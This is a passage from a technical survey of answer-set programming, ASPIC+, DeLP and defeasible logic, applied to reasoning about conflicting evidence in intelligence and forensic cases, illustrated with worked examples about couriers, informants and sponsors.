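| -v, -m | c | c, -b | fails: neither denial follows |
| -v, -c | m | m | fails: neither denial follows |
| -m, -c | v | v | fails: neither denial follows |
| -v, -m, -c | none | nothing | fails: no denial follows |

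In the second row, the guess contains -v, so step 2 deletes the default for v. The defaults for m and c remain, without their `not` conditions, and yield m and c. The program then derives -b from c, and -v from m and -b. The result matches the guess.

The program has exactly three answer sets, and each sets aside one report. In the first, the flight record is misleading, and the courier met the buyer in Cairo. In the second, the courier was in Vienna and the buyer in Cairo, and they did not meet. In the third, they met in Vienna, and the passport stamp is misleading. The analyst gets three coherent accounts to investigate, but v, m, c and b are each missing from at least one answer set, so none of these atoms is a cautious conclusion. The program's answer to whether the buyer was in Vienna is "unknown". The rented warehouse is again a cautious conclusion because it belongs to all three answer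 sets.

It is tempting to read the three sets as odds of one in three that the buyer was in Vienna. Suppose a hotel bill turns up as further evidence that he was there, and the analyst encodes it as another default with its own strict rule and reversed form:

```
 h :- hotel_bill, not -h.
 b :- h.
-h :- -b.
```

The evidence for Vienna has grown, but there are still three answer sets, and b is still in only one of them. In the other two, the program discards the hotel bill along with the flight record or the intercept.

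Adding only some of the reversed forms can be worse than adding none, because the program then gives a definite answer. If only `-c :- b.` is added to the original Vienna program, nothing can block v or m, and the single answer set says that the buyer was in Vienna and the passport stamp is wrong. If only `-v :- m, -b.` is added, the single answer set says that the buyer was in Cairo and the flight record is wrong. In both cases, the sources end up ranked because a rule was left out, not because anyone chose the ranking. An analyst who gets a single answer from plainly conflicting evidence should first check for missing reversed forms.

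### Choices, constraints and counting

The default encoding gives up as little as it can. An analyst may also want to consider that two of the reports are misleading, or all three. Answer-set languages have choice rules for this, written with braces:

```
report(flight).    report(intercept).    report(stamp).
{ misleading(R) } :- report(R).
 v :- not misleading(flight).
 m :- not misleading(intercept).
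 c :- not misleading(stamp).
 b :- v, m.
-b :- c.
```

The choice rule lets the solver mark each report as misleading or leave it unmarked, which gives eight combinations. Only the combination with no misleading reports leads to a contradiction, so there are seven answer sets. The buyer was in Vienna in one of them and not in Vienna in three, and the other three do not determine whether he was there. The program needs no reversed forms because the choice rule already allows any report to be misleading.

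Numbers around the braces set lower and upper limits on how many atoms are chosen. `1 { misleading(R) : report(R) } 1.` requires exactly one misleading report and brings back three answer sets. `#minimize { 1,R : misleading(R) }.` has the same effect here because it keeps only the answer sets with the fewest misleading reports. It can also use weights, so that rejecting a good source carries a larger penalty than rejecting a poor one.

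A hard constraint is a rule without a conclusion, and it removes every answer set in which its conditions hold. If the border police confirm the stamp, adding `:- misleading(stamp).` reduces the seven answer sets to three. Constraints can only remove answer sets. In the default encoding of the Vienna case, replacing the reversed forms with a constraint against v, m and c together would still leave the program without an answer set, because the constraint would not block any default.

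Disjunction suits a source who is vague, for example one who reports that the buyer works for A or for B:

```
works_for(buyer,a) ; works_for(buyer,b) :- tip.
```

This gives one answer set for each employer. Since answer sets contain no more than the rules require, neither includes both employers unless another rule supports the second. A choice rule without limits would also allow both or neither.

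Programs can count and add as well. *Hybrid ASP-based Approach to Pattern Mining* (2018) defines the usual operations, including `#count`, `#sum`, `#min` and `#max`. An analyst could use the first to require corroboration:

```
corroborated(M) :- claim(M), #count { S : reported(S,M), independent(S) } >= 2.
```

The rule is reliable only if the facts about which sources are independent are correct. Legal applications have used these features more heavily. *XAI-LAW* (2026) encodes the Italian Criminal Code as an answer-set program that uses constraints, cardinality limits and aggregates to predict and explain legal decisions.

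### Questions about travellers

The best-known attempt to apply answer sets to intelligence questions began in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission had described how the attackers travelled and met in places such as Hamburg, Madrid and Phoenix. In *Answer set programming as the basis for a Homeland Security QAS* (QAS stands for "query answering system"), Baral, Gelfond and Scherl (2005) imagined an analyst asking a computer who had met whom and when. With such a system, learning that "Mukhtar" was a nickname of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed would have revealed new connections at once. ARDA, a research office of the US intelligence community, funded the project.

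A worked example in Baral, Gelfond and Scherl's *Using answer set programming to answer complex queries*, from the year before, shows how the system reasons. An analyst has a two-sentence text saying that John spent December 10 in Paris and took a plane to Baghdad the next morning, planning to meet Bob, who was waiting for him there. The analyst asks whether John was in the Middle East in mid-December and, if so, whether he met Bob there.

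The text answers neither question without background knowledge, which the program keeps in four modules. The geography module places Baghdad in Iraq and Iraq in the Middle East, and treats its list of places as complete. The travel module has a default that a traveller arrives unless something interferes, and another that people and things stay where they are:

```
located(X,Place,S+1) :- located(X,Place,S), not -located(X,Place,S+1).
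```

By default, a person who is in a place at one step is still there at the next step unless the program can show otherwise. This default keeps Bob in Baghdad without any report that he stayed. John's flight puts him in Baghdad, and the travel module uses the geography facts to derive that he is no longer in Paris, which blocks the default that would have kept him there. The calendar module counts the days between the 10th and the 20th as the middle of a month. The answer to the first question is yes.

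The second question needs the fourth module, whose main default is that people normally follow their plans. A planned meeting takes place unless the program can derive that it did not, which it can do if a participant is elsewhere. John and Bob are both in Baghdad, so the program answers that they met. No source reported the meeting. The program inferred it from a plan, assuming that the flight was uninterrupted and that Bob waited, but the answer is the same "yes" that an eyewitness report would produce. An analyst would want to know whether the meeting was reported or inferred before putting it in an assessment.

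The story in which police arrest John in Rome shows how defaults can be overridden. The program treats a trip as a moving object whose participants share its location. The arrest ends John's participation, so the trip can continue to Baghdad without him, while he stays in Rome by the default that people remain where they are. Because the program allows a person only one position at a time, it can answer "no" rather than "unknown" when asked whether John is in Baghdad.

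Dates caused the most trouble, because answer-set solvers replace the variables in each rule with every possible value before searching, and rules with several date variables produce an unmanageable number of copies. Baral and colleagues therefore numbered the steps of a story from 0 to 5 and used a second program, written in another kind of logic programming, to match the steps to calendar dates. This second program respects the dates in the text, the order of steps and typical durations, such as 3 to 21 days to get a passport. The system also had a planning module. One of its test questions was whether John, who is in Boston without a passport on December 1, can leave for Paris on December 3. The module searches for a sequence of actions that gets him there, and answers yes if it finds an answer set. It finds none, because getting a passport takes at least three days.

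By 2005 the group had built the theory of travel, the geography and calendar modules and the planning module, and their system could reason to a limited extent about people's intentions. They still planned to add "what if" questions and theories of money transfers and weapons of mass destruction. Their papers contain worked examples but no trial with analysts. They called the suitability of answer sets a hypothesis they had yet to demonstrate.

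Work on travel questions continued in 2012, when Yana Todorova and Gelfond wrote about locating participants and counting groups, according to the Knowledge Representation Lab's *Papers* page. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) combined language models, which can translate stories and questions into logic, with answer-set rules about actions and their effects, and included a method for learning such rules.

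### Criminal investigations

More recent uses come from police work. *How Answer Set Programming Can Help In Digital Forensic Investigation* (Costantini, De Gasperis and Olivieri, 2015) turns parts of three real cases from the Carabinieri, an Italian police force, into short programs, each adapted from an existing program for a well-known puzzle. Olivieri served in the force's scientific investigation department.

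In the first, investigators had files recovered from a damaged disk without their names, and a separate list of names. The program pairs names with files of matching type and size. For an example with three files and three names, Costantini and colleagues list eight answer sets as possible hypotheses. Only two give each file one name. The other six give one file two names and another none, which the rules as printed do not allow. Working through the reduct by hand leaves only the two one-to-one matchings.

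The second case concerns a suspect whose phone and other devices recorded some of his positions but were off around the time of the crime. The program divides the map into squares and fills in the missing steps by treating them as a number puzzle called Hidato. It finds two routes in a grid of 36 squares, and Costantini and colleagues consider both compatible with guilt. They also write that the police must release the suspect if no route exists. Both inferences are unsafe because the solver correctly applies rules that describe the puzzle rather than how people move. A Hidato route must enter every square exactly once, so any solution passes through the scene of the crime. If a guilty suspect stood still for a while or crossed the same square twice, the puzzle would have no solution and he would go free.

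The third program checks an alibi. The suspect claims he went from home to his office, then to the victim's door, and raised the alarm as soon as he opened it. The program looks for sequences of actions that fit this account. If he raised the alarm at step 3, only one sequence fits, and it leaves him no time to commit the crime. If he raised it at step 5, many sequences fit, including one in which he spends a step at the scene doing something unknown. This is a sensible use of answer sets because the extra time produces specific stories that investigators can check, such as a return trip to the office. The result depends on how well the steps match real travel times. Costantini, De Gasperis and Olivieri (2019) sketched a similar decision-support system for investigators in *Digital forensics and investigations meet artificial intelligence*.

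A European research network called DigForASP continued this work from 2018 to 2023. Lisi and Sterlicchio (2023), in *Declarative AI and Digital Forensics*, describe programs that search the anonymised phone records of four suspects in a real case for habits. One program found that on two different days a suspect texted or called a certain person and then received calls from two others, in the same order each time. Another found that one suspect received most of her calls in the afternoon. Sterlicchio showed the work to the head of forensics at the Geneva police, who took an interest in it. In these programs each answer set describes one pattern in the data, and all the patterns can be true together. Cautious conclusions would therefore be pointless, because a pattern is not doubtful just because it is missing from the answer set that describes another.

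Work on conflicting times is closer to the Vienna case. *Inferring High-Level Events from Timestamped Data* (2026) presents HEVA, a prototype for medical data. Users can ask for every consistent timeline, each as a separate answer set, or for a single preferred or cautious timeline. In *Neurosymbolic AI in Digital Forensics*, Camarda (2025) reports work on a similar tool for investigators, which considers several scenarios at once when timestamps are unreliable.

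Camarda has also studied conflicting testimony, with Ianni, in *A Study on Contradiction Detection Using a Neuro-Symbolic Approach*. An OpenAI language model turns two statements into facts and lists which of their verbs are incompatible. An answer-set solver then applies rules written by people to decide whether the statements contradict each other. Camarda and Ianni report an accuracy of about 84%, but on only 31 pairs of statements, 16 of them contradictory. Each statement describes a single action, and the rules assume that both concern the same event, so the solver always finds a contradiction when two witnesses name different attackers. The results also depend a good deal on the language model's judgements about verbs. The example in its instructions treats "kill" and "beat" as incompatible, although a witness who saw Mary beating Peter may have seen her kill him.

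## Drawing conclusions with arguments and counterarguments

When sources contradict each other, an answer-set solver returns several complete accounts of what happened and leaves the analyst to compare them. Argument-based systems start from a single statement, collect the reasons for it, look for reasons against those reasons, and continue until one side has no reply left. ASPIC+ and DeLP both do this with facts, strict rules and defeasible rules, but they differ over what counts as an argument, when two arguments conflict and how a dispute ends.

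### Building an argument in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying systems, so its users choose the logical language and the rules. The version closest to logic programming suits the three cases, and *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used. Users also supply a knowledge base of axioms and ordinary premises, of which only the ordinary premises can be attacked.

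Every item in the knowledge base is an argument for itself. If the system has arguments for all the conditions of a rule, it can add the rule and obtain a new argument for the rule's conclusion. In the Vienna case, this produces eight arguments:

```
V1: flight record      M1: intercept      C1: passport stamp
V2: V1 ⇒ v             M2: M1 ⇒ m         C2: C1 ⇒ c
E:  V2, M2 → b                            C3: C2 → ¬b
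```

E is the argument that the buyer was in Vienna, because the courier was there and met him. It contains the subarguments V1, V2, M1 and M2. The last rule in E is strict, but E is a defeasible argument because its subarguments use two defeasible rules. An argument is strict only if it uses no defeasible rules.

### Three ways to attack an argument

Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, introduce the ways an argument can be attacked with a small investigation. Suppose investigators assume that John was in Holland Park one morning. Holland Park is in London, so they conclude that John was in London. Then Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Jan's testimony undermines the argument, meaning it attacks an ordinary premise.

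Suppose instead that, according to the file, a jogger saw John in the park. John's presence there is now the conclusion of a defeasible rule about the reliability of eyesight, and Jan's testimony that John was in Amsterdam rebuts it. Suppose also that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. Jan therefore has a reason to lie. This undercuts the inference from Jan's testimony to John's being in Amsterdam, but does not show that John was elsewhere.

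To make undercutting possible, ASPIC+ lets the user name each defeasible rule, as in version C of the passenger rule. An argument that concludes ¬r undercuts every argument that uses the rule named r. The condition `not ab(r1)` has a similar effect in answer-set programs. Some logicians would go further and make every step deductive by adding a premise that witnesses are behaving normally, so that all attacks are on premises. Modgil and Prakken see some merit in keeping defeasible steps, because people jump to conclusions and then argue about them.

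In ASPIC+, an argument cannot attack a strict step in another argument, so it can rebut only a conclusion that comes directly from a defeasible rule. If the conditions of a strict rule are true, its conclusion must be true, so evidence against the conclusion is also evidence against at least one condition. For example, it would make no sense to accept that John was in Holland Park but deny that he was in London.

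This is why the Vienna case needs the transposed forms of its strict rules. E and C3 contradict each other, but neither can rebut the other because both end in strict rules. From m and ¬b, the transposed rule m, ¬b → ¬v produces an argument that the courier was not in Vienna. This argument rebuts V2, whose last rule is defeasible, and therefore also attacks E, which contains V2. Transposition thus turns a conflict between two strict conclusions into an attack on the defeasible steps behind them.

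The restriction is controversial. Bowers and colleagues' tool uses ASPIC-, a variant that allows unrestricted rebut. Under unrestricted rebut, an argument can attack any conclusion that depends on a defeasible rule, even if the last rule is strict. They cite an empirical study that found this closer to how people evaluate arguments, but the sponsor case shows a danger in allowing it.

### From attacks to defeats

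Undermining and rebutting attacks succeed, and so count as defeats, unless the attacking argument ranks below the subargument it attacks. Since the attacker is compared with that subargument rather than the whole argument, a strong final step does not protect a weak earlier one. Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of ranking. Deriving a ranking of arguments from a ranking of rules requires a separate choice, and the main options are to compare the arguments' last defeasible rules or their weakest ones.

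In the three cases no source ranks above another, so every attack is a defeat.

### Extensions

Once the system knows which arguments defeat which, it ignores their content, as Dung proposed, and looks for sets of arguments that a reasonable person could hold together. These definitions apply to a set S of arguments:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S defeats a member of S.
- S defends an argument if, for every argument that defeats it, some member of S defeats that attacker in turn.
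- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. There is always exactly one.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. There is always at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it. There may be none.

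The grounded extension is built in rounds. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. F(∅) contains the arguments that nothing defeats, F(F(∅)) adds those that F(∅) defends, and so on until nothing changes. In the Holland Park example, the first round contains the argument that Jan has a reason to lie. This argument defeats Jan's testimony, so the testimony never enters the extension, and the second round adds the argument that John was in the park and therefore in London.

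Stable extensions resemble answer sets and, like them, may not exist. Suppose one informant reports that a second fabricates his reports, the second says the same of a third, and the third says the same of the first. If the program treats each accusation as an undercutter, there is no stable extension. Accepting the first informant's report means rejecting the second's, but then nothing defeats the third's, which discredits the first. If the file also contains an unrelated report about a rented warehouse, that report belongs to no stable extension either. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension both exclude the three informants' reports and include the warehouse report.

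### The sponsor case with extensions

In the sponsor case, an invoice links the buyer to organisation A and phone records link him to B. ASPIC+ builds eight arguments:

```
I1: invoice                    P1: phone records
I2: I1 ⇒ A                     P2: P1 ⇒ B
I3: I2 → ¬B                    P3: P2 → ¬A
I4: I2 ⇒ military purpose      P4: P2 ⇒ military purpose
```

I3 concludes ¬B, so it rebuts P2, which concludes B by a defeasible rule. It therefore also defeats P3 and P4, which contain P2. In the same way, P3 defeats I2, I3 and I4. Nothing attacks the two documents themselves.

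The first round of the construction yields I1 and P1. These defeat nothing, so they defend no further argument, and the construction stops. The grounded extension contains the arguments for the invoice and the phone records, but none for a sponsor or a military purpose.

There are two preferred extensions. One contains both documents with I2, I3 and I4, and the other contains both documents with P2, P3 and P4. Each is also stable, because I3 defeats everything the first leaves out, and P3 does the same for the second. In both, the buyer buys for military purposes, but he works for A in one and for B in the other.

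The two accounts support the same purpose with different arguments, and definitions in the literature differ on whether this makes it a sceptical conclusion. Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues, in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*, call a statement sceptically accepted if every extension contains some argument for it. The military purpose is therefore a sceptical conclusion under preferred extensions. García and colleagues require a single argument that belongs to every extension. I4 and P4 each belong to only one extension, so the military purpose is only a credulous conclusion by this definition. An analyst needs to know which definition the software uses when it labels a conclusion "sceptically accepted". Whether such a floating conclusion deserves belief is a separate question.

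Unrestricted rebut makes the result worse. I2, which concludes A, now attacks P3, which concludes ¬A by a strict rule, and P2 attacks I3. This creates a third preferred extension, which contains both documents, I2, P2, I4 and P4. No member attacks another, and I2 and P2 attack the only arguments that attack them. The extension therefore concludes that the buyer works for both A and B, which the strict rules forbid. The grounded extension still contains only the two documents. García and colleagues cite a proof by Caminada, Modgil and Oren that unrestricted rebut cannot produce such contradictions in the grounded extension if the strict rules include their reversed forms and the ranking covers all the defeasible rules. ASPIC- uses only the grounded extension.

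### Arguments in DeLP

García and Simari write Π for the facts and strict rules of a DeLP program. An argument for a literal L is a set of defeasible rules that meets three conditions:

1. L follows from Π together with the set.
2. Π together with the set does not yield any literal and its denial.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The argument does not include the facts or strict rules. In the sponsor case, the single rule "invoice ⇒ A" is an argument for A and, through the strict rule, also for ¬B.

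Because of the consistency condition, no DeLP argument defeats itself or contradicts what follows from the facts and strict rules alone. If the airline's confirmation that the courier did not fly is added to the program as a fact, the passenger list no longer provides an argument that he flew. *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025) explains that in most other systems, new information can add counterarguments but never removes an argument. In ASPIC+, the argument from the passenger list would remain but be defeated, so the conclusion that he flew fails in both systems.

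The third condition excludes arguments with redundant steps. Suppose a flight record and a hotel bill each indicate that the courier was in Vienna, and a longer argument uses this statement twice. In ASPIC+, the argument can derive the statement from the same document both times or from a different document each time. Parsons and Cohen, in *On the relationship between DeLP and ASPIC+*, show with an example of this form that DeLP admits only arguments that use the same document both times.

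DeLP also detects conflicts differently. Two literals disagree if adding both to Π produces a contradiction. An argument attacks another if its conclusion disagrees with the conclusion of one of the other's subarguments. In the sponsor case, A and B disagree because A strictly implies ¬B. The phone-record argument for B therefore attacks the invoice argument for A without a separate step to ¬A.

Basic DeLP has no undercutting, so a program moved between ASPIC+ and DeLP can yield different conclusions. Parsons and Cohen give an example in which an argument for ¬b outranks an argument for b, but an undercutter disables one of the rules behind ¬b. In ASPIC+, the undercutter defeats the argument for ¬b, so the grounded extension contains the argument for b. In basic DeLP, the rule's name is an ordinary literal that no other rule mentions, so the argument for ¬b survives and DeLP concludes ¬b.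 Later versions of DeLP label their rules and allow undercutting. García and Simari's extension with default negation can also express exceptions, because an argument for p defeats any argument that assumes `not p`.

### Proper and blocking defeaters

When one argument attacks another, DeLP compares the attacker with the subargument under attack. If the attacker is better, it is a proper defeater. If neither is better, the attacker is a blocking defeater. If the attacker is worse, the attack fails. The user can choose the method of comparison. By default, DeLP prefers the argument that relies on more specific information, as in the stock example, where "good price and risky company" beats "good price".

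A defeater is itself an argument and may have defeaters of its own. An argumentation line is a sequence in which each argument defeats the one before it. The first, third and fifth arguments support the original conclusion, and the second, fourth and sixth interfere with it. Without restrictions, a line could go on forever or reach its end by a trick, so García and Simari call a line acceptable only under four conditions:

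1. The line is finite.
2. The supporting arguments are consistent with each other and with Π, and so are the interfering arguments.
3. No argument in the line is a subargument of an earlier one.
4. If an argument is a blocking defeater of the one before it, only a proper defeater may answer it.

Under the second condition, a side cannot defend itself with an argument that contradicts its own position. García and Simari give a program that would establish both p and ¬p if argumentation lines could break this condition.

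The third condition prevents circular disputes. Prakken had pointed out that two arguments can be proper defeaters of each other, because each attacks a weak part of the other, so a dispute could alternate between them endlessly. The condition excludes repeating an earlier argument or any of its subarguments, since repeating only a part can restart the same circle.

García and Simari explain the fourth condition with an animal named Hobbes, who is a baby, a pet and a tiger. Babies and pets are normally not dangerous, but tigers normally are. The argument from "tiger" is a blocking defeater for the argument from "baby". If the argument from "pet" could then be used against the argument from "tiger", Hobbes would count as not dangerous because two reasons outnumber one. The fourth condition rules this out because the argument from "pet" is also only a blocking defeater.

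### The dialectical tree

An argument may have several defeaters, and each defeater may have several of its own, so the acceptable lines that start from one argument form a tree, which García and Simari call a dialectical tree. The following program has the same structure as their stock-market example. In it, the courier is on the passenger list, the airline paid him a refund, and the refund was for baggage only.

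```
listed                     ⇒  flew
listed, cancelled          ⇒  ¬flew
refund                     ⇒  cancelled
refund, baggage only       ⇒  ¬cancelled
```

The argument from the passenger list has a proper defeater, which concludes from the refund that the courier cancelled and so did not fly. This defeater is more specific because it uses both the passenger list and the cancellation. The defeater has its own proper defeater, because a refund for baggage only is a more specific reason about cancellation than a refund alone.

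DeLP marks the tree from the leaves up. A leaf is undefeated. Any other argument is undefeated if all the arguments directly below it are defeated, and defeated otherwise. The baggage argument is a leaf, so it is undefeated. The cancellation argument is therefore defeated, which leaves the original argument undefeated. A literal is warranted if at least one argument for it is undefeated at the root of its own tree, so DeLP concludes that the courier flew.

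Now suppose that the cameras in the arrival hall have no image of him, and the analyst adds a rule that this is a reason to believe he did not fly. Neither this reason nor the passenger list is more specific than the other, so the new argument is a blocking defeater, and no proper defeater is available to answer it:

```
flew: on the passenger list                          defeated
├─ ¬flew: listed, but cancelled (refund)             defeated
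│  └─ ¬cancelled: the refund was for baggage only    undefeated
└─ ¬flew: no image on the arrival cameras            undefeated
```

The literal "flew" is no longer warranted, but "¬flew" does not become warranted either. In the tree for the camera argument, the passenger-list argument is a blocking defeater. The cancellation argument is a proper defeater of the passenger-list argument, but the baggage argument defeats the cancellation argument.

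### Yes, no, undecided and unknown

DeLP answers a query about a literal with "yes" if the literal is warranted, "no" if its denial is warranted, "undecided" if neither is warranted, and "unknown" if the literal is not in the program's language. In the passenger example, the answer is "yes" before the camera evidence and "undecided" after it.

DeLP answers "undecided" both when sources contradict each other and when evidence is missing. Suppose the program contains the rule that hostile control of the informant (k) counts against the meeting, but no source has reported anything about k. DeLP answers "undecided" for k because k occurs in the program. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to check whether the program yields any argument for k or ¬k.

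### The sponsor case in DeLP

DeLP has two arguments for the military purpose. One consists of the rules "invoice ⇒ A" and "A ⇒ military purpose", and the other of "phone records ⇒ B" and "B ⇒ military purpose".

Take the invoice argument. Its subargument for A disagrees with the phone-record argument for B. Neither document is more specific than the other and the program does not rank them, so the phone-record argument is a blocking defeater. The only possible reply is that the invoice shows that the buyer works for A and therefore not for B. But this reply is also a blocking defeater, and the fourth condition allows only a proper one. The third condition would exclude it too, because the rule "invoice ⇒ A" is already part of the first argument. The line ends there:

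```
military purpose: invoice, so A, so military         defeated
└─ B: phone records                                  undefeated
```

The other argument fails in the same way, with the invoice as the blocking defeater. The claim of a military purpose is not warranted, and nothing supports its denial, so the answer is "undecided". The answers about A and B are also "undecided".

A second invoice that points to A would not change this. The third condition would allow it as a reply because it is new to the line, but the fourth would exclude it because it is still a blocking defeater. The grounded extension in ASPIC+ would not change either. Corroboration therefore has no effect in either system unless the program explicitly gives it weight, for example by ranking a conclusion from two independent documents above a conclusion from one.

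### Answering queries or computing extensions

García and Simari designed DeLP around queries, as in other logic programming systems. The system looks for an argument for the queried literal, then for a defeater, then for a defeater of the defeater, finishing each line before starting the next. It can skip any part of the tree that no longer affects the result, as chess programs do. In the passenger example, a system that examined the camera evidence first would find the root defeated and skip the refund. The system also considers the arguments for the literal one at a time and stops when one succeeds. This saves a lot of work because the number of arguments can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

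García and Simari also wanted the outcome to depend on the whole program without requiring the programmer to write down how the rules interact. In the passenger example, the programmer did not have to specify that the baggage rule protects the first rule from the second, because DeLP determined this by building the tree. They also saw their conditions on lines as a way to adjust the system, since changing a condition produces a different style of dispute and leaves everything else the same.

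García and Simari revised the conditions in 2014 and again later, after Prakken pointed out cases in which they gave unsuitable results. Because the conditions can vary, two programs that both implement DeLP may answer the same query differently.

Dung's extensions define which arguments to accept independently of how a system builds arguments or searches through them. Parsons and Cohen credit Dung's work with separating these tasks and giving the field a common standard, and Prakken calls Dung's frameworks "the generally accepted formal foundation of the field". A result about grounded extensions therefore holds for every system that uses them. For example, Modgil and Prakken (2018) proved in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that ASPIC+ meets the usual consistency and closure requirements under certain assumptions. The same arguments also support both sceptical and credulous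 reasoning. In the sponsor case, the preferred extensions describe two rival accounts that a team could investigate, while DeLP returns only "undecided" and the tree behind it.

Prakken objects more specifically that DeLP's conditions can warrant an argument even though the argument that defends it is not warranted. Dung's definitions exclude this, because an admissible set must contain the arguments that defend its members.

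Queries can still be answered under Dung's definitions, because a two-player game can decide whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension. The proponent puts forward the argument, and the players then take turns defeating each other's last move. The opponent may use any defeater, but the proponent may use only strict defeaters, which the target does not defeat in return, and may not repeat an argument. A player who cannot move loses. The argument belongs to the grounded extension if and only if the proponent can win whatever the opponent does.

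In the sponsor case, the proponent opens with I4, the invoice argument for the military purpose, and the opponent replies with P3, which concludes that the buyer does not work for A. Only I3 defeats P3, but P3 also defeats I3, so the proponent has no legal move and loses. The dispute is almost the same in DeLP. The main difference is that only the proponent's replies must be stronger here, whereas DeLP's fourth condition applies to both sides.

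García and colleagues, who include Prakken and both designers of DeLP, recommend developing a version of DeLP that replaces the four conditions with the rules of this game. They show that the game treats all the examples that motivated the conditions as García and Simari wanted. This change would also return DeLP to its origins, because DeLP grew out of Simari and Loui's system, which used a method that Dung later proved equivalent to the grounded extension. García and colleagues also proved that the revised DeLP accepts the same arguments as ASPIC+ with the grounded extension if both use the same definition of attack and the same ranking, and all ASPIC+ arguments are minimal and consistent in DeLP's sense.

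## Drawing one set of conclusions with defeasible logic and the well-founded semantics

The grounded extension gives an analyst a single set of conclusions, but a system has to build arguments to find it. Defeasible logic and the well-founded semantics also give a single result, computed directly from the rules. Defeasible logic compares the rules for a literal with the rules against it. The well-founded semantics, which comes from logic programming, assigns every literal the value true, false or undefined.

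### Defeaters and the superiority relation

A program in defeasible logic consists of facts, strict rules, defeasible rules, defeaters and a superiority relation. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, define a defeater (⇝) as a rule that can prevent a conclusion but never support one. For example, an animal's great weight is evidence against concluding that it flies, but is not enough to conclude that it doesn't. In the informant case, an analyst could replace `k ⇒ ¬meeting` with `k ⇝ ¬meeting`. Hostile control of the informant (k) would then stop the program from concluding that the meeting took place, but would not support concluding that it didn't.

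Like the rule it replaces, and unlike an undercutter, this defeater would also cancel the support from a hotel bill. The analyst can avoid this by ranking the hotel bill's rule above the defeater, or by giving the informant's report a step of its own:

```
informant's report  ⇒  credible
credible            ⇒  meeting
k                   ⇝  ¬credible
hotel bill          ⇒  meeting
```

The superiority relation is a list of pairs such as r > s, which means that rule r overrides rule s. It matters only when the two rules have opposite conclusions. In the Vienna case, ranking the flight record's rule above the passport stamp's would change nothing, because their conclusions, v and c, are not opposites.

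### How the logic proves a literal

The most widely used version is one that David Billington formulated in 1993 from one of Nute's logics. It accepts a literal p, written +∂p, if facts and strict rules alone prove p, or if all of these conditions hold:

1. The program has a strict or defeasible rule for p, and the logic has proved all the rule's conditions.
2. The logic has shown that facts and strict rules alone cannot prove ¬p.
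3. For every rule for ¬p, including defeaters, the logic has either shown that one of the rule's conditions is unprovable or found a superior rule for p whose conditions it has proved.

The logic also proves negative results. It marks p as unprovable, written −∂p, if it has shown that facts and strict rules alone cannot prove p, and at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Every rule for p has an unprovable condition.
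2. Facts and strict rules prove ¬p.
3. The logic has proved all the conditions of some rule for ¬p, and every rule for p either has an unprovable condition or is not superior to that rule.

Both k and ¬k can be unprovable, so "unprovable" does not mean false. A conclusion is unprovable only if the logic can show that it has no proof. Suppose two informants vouch for each other and nothing else bears on their reliability. The logic can neither prove that either is reliable nor show that no proof exists, because each attempt leads back to the other informant. Now suppose that the first informant's reliability would be a reason to believe that a meeting took place, and a border record is a reason to deny it. The logic cannot accept the denial, because it cannot discard the rule that supports the meeting.

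Billington proved that this logic accepts both a literal and its negation only if the facts and strict rules alone prove both. If an analyst enters two contradictory facts, the logic accepts both, but the contradiction does not imply every other literal in the program, as it would in classical logic.

### The informant case with ambiguity blocking

In the informant case, where two equal sources disagree about k, the standard logic reasons as follows:

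1. The three reports are facts, so the logic accepts them. There are no strict rules, so facts and strict rules alone cannot prove k, the meeting or their denials.
2. Source 1 supports k. Source 2's rule for ¬k also applies, and source 1's rule is not superior to it, so k is unprovable.
3. For the same reason, ¬k is unprovable.
4. The informant's report supports the meeting. The only opposing rule depends on k, which is unprovable, so the logic discards that rule.
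5. The logic accepts that the meeting took place.

This is ambiguity blocking. The two sources cancel each other, and the dispute has no effect beyond k.

### Ambiguity propagation

In *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues write the proof conditions as a short logic program and change one clause to turn the ambiguity-blocking logic into an ambiguity-propagating one. An opposing rule counts in the blocking logic only if the logic has proved its conditions, whereas in the propagating logic its conditions need only have support. A literal has support if facts and strict rules prove it, or if some rule for it has supported conditions and no superior rule with proved conditions opposes that rule.

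In the informant case, source 1 supports k, so the rule `k ⇒ ¬meeting` now counts against the meeting. The informant's report does not outrank this rule, so the logic does not accept the meeting. It does not accept ¬meeting either, because that would still require a proof of k, so the meeting remains undecided.

The two policies differ here only when the sources are tied. If source 2 outranks source 1, k loses its support and both logics accept the meeting. If source 1 outranks source 2, both logics accept k and leave the meeting undecided.

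Governatori and Maher (2017) prove in *Annotated Defeasible Logic* that the blocking logic accepts everything the propagating logic accepts. They also show why someone might want both in one program. In their example, equally reliable evidence points for and against a defendant's responsibility, and the law presumes innocence. The blocking logic concludes that the defendant is not guilty. If another rule grants compensation to people found not guilty and overrides a default of no compensation, the blocking logic also concludes that the defendant receives compensation, although nobody has refuted the evidence against him. The propagating logic reaches no conclusion about compensation.

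Governatori and Maher therefore let the programmer attach a proof method to each condition of a rule. If the compensation rule requires a proof of "not guilty" under propagation, and blocking applies everywhere else, the program concludes that no compensation is due. The stricter test for that one condition reverses the final conclusion. An analyst who demands stronger proof for one condition may therefore make some other conclusion easier to reach.

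### Team defeat

Suppose a passenger list and a gate scan indicate that the courier flew, while a neighbour and a colleague each report seeing him in town at the time. The passenger list outranks the neighbour and the gate scan outranks the colleague, and there are no other rankings. Standard defeasible logic accepts that the courier flew because it allows team defeat, in which different supporting rules can override different opposing rules. Without team defeat, a single rule would have to override every opposing rule, so the conclusion would fail because neither record outranks both witnesses. The grounded extension does not include the flight either, because each of the four arguments has a defeater.

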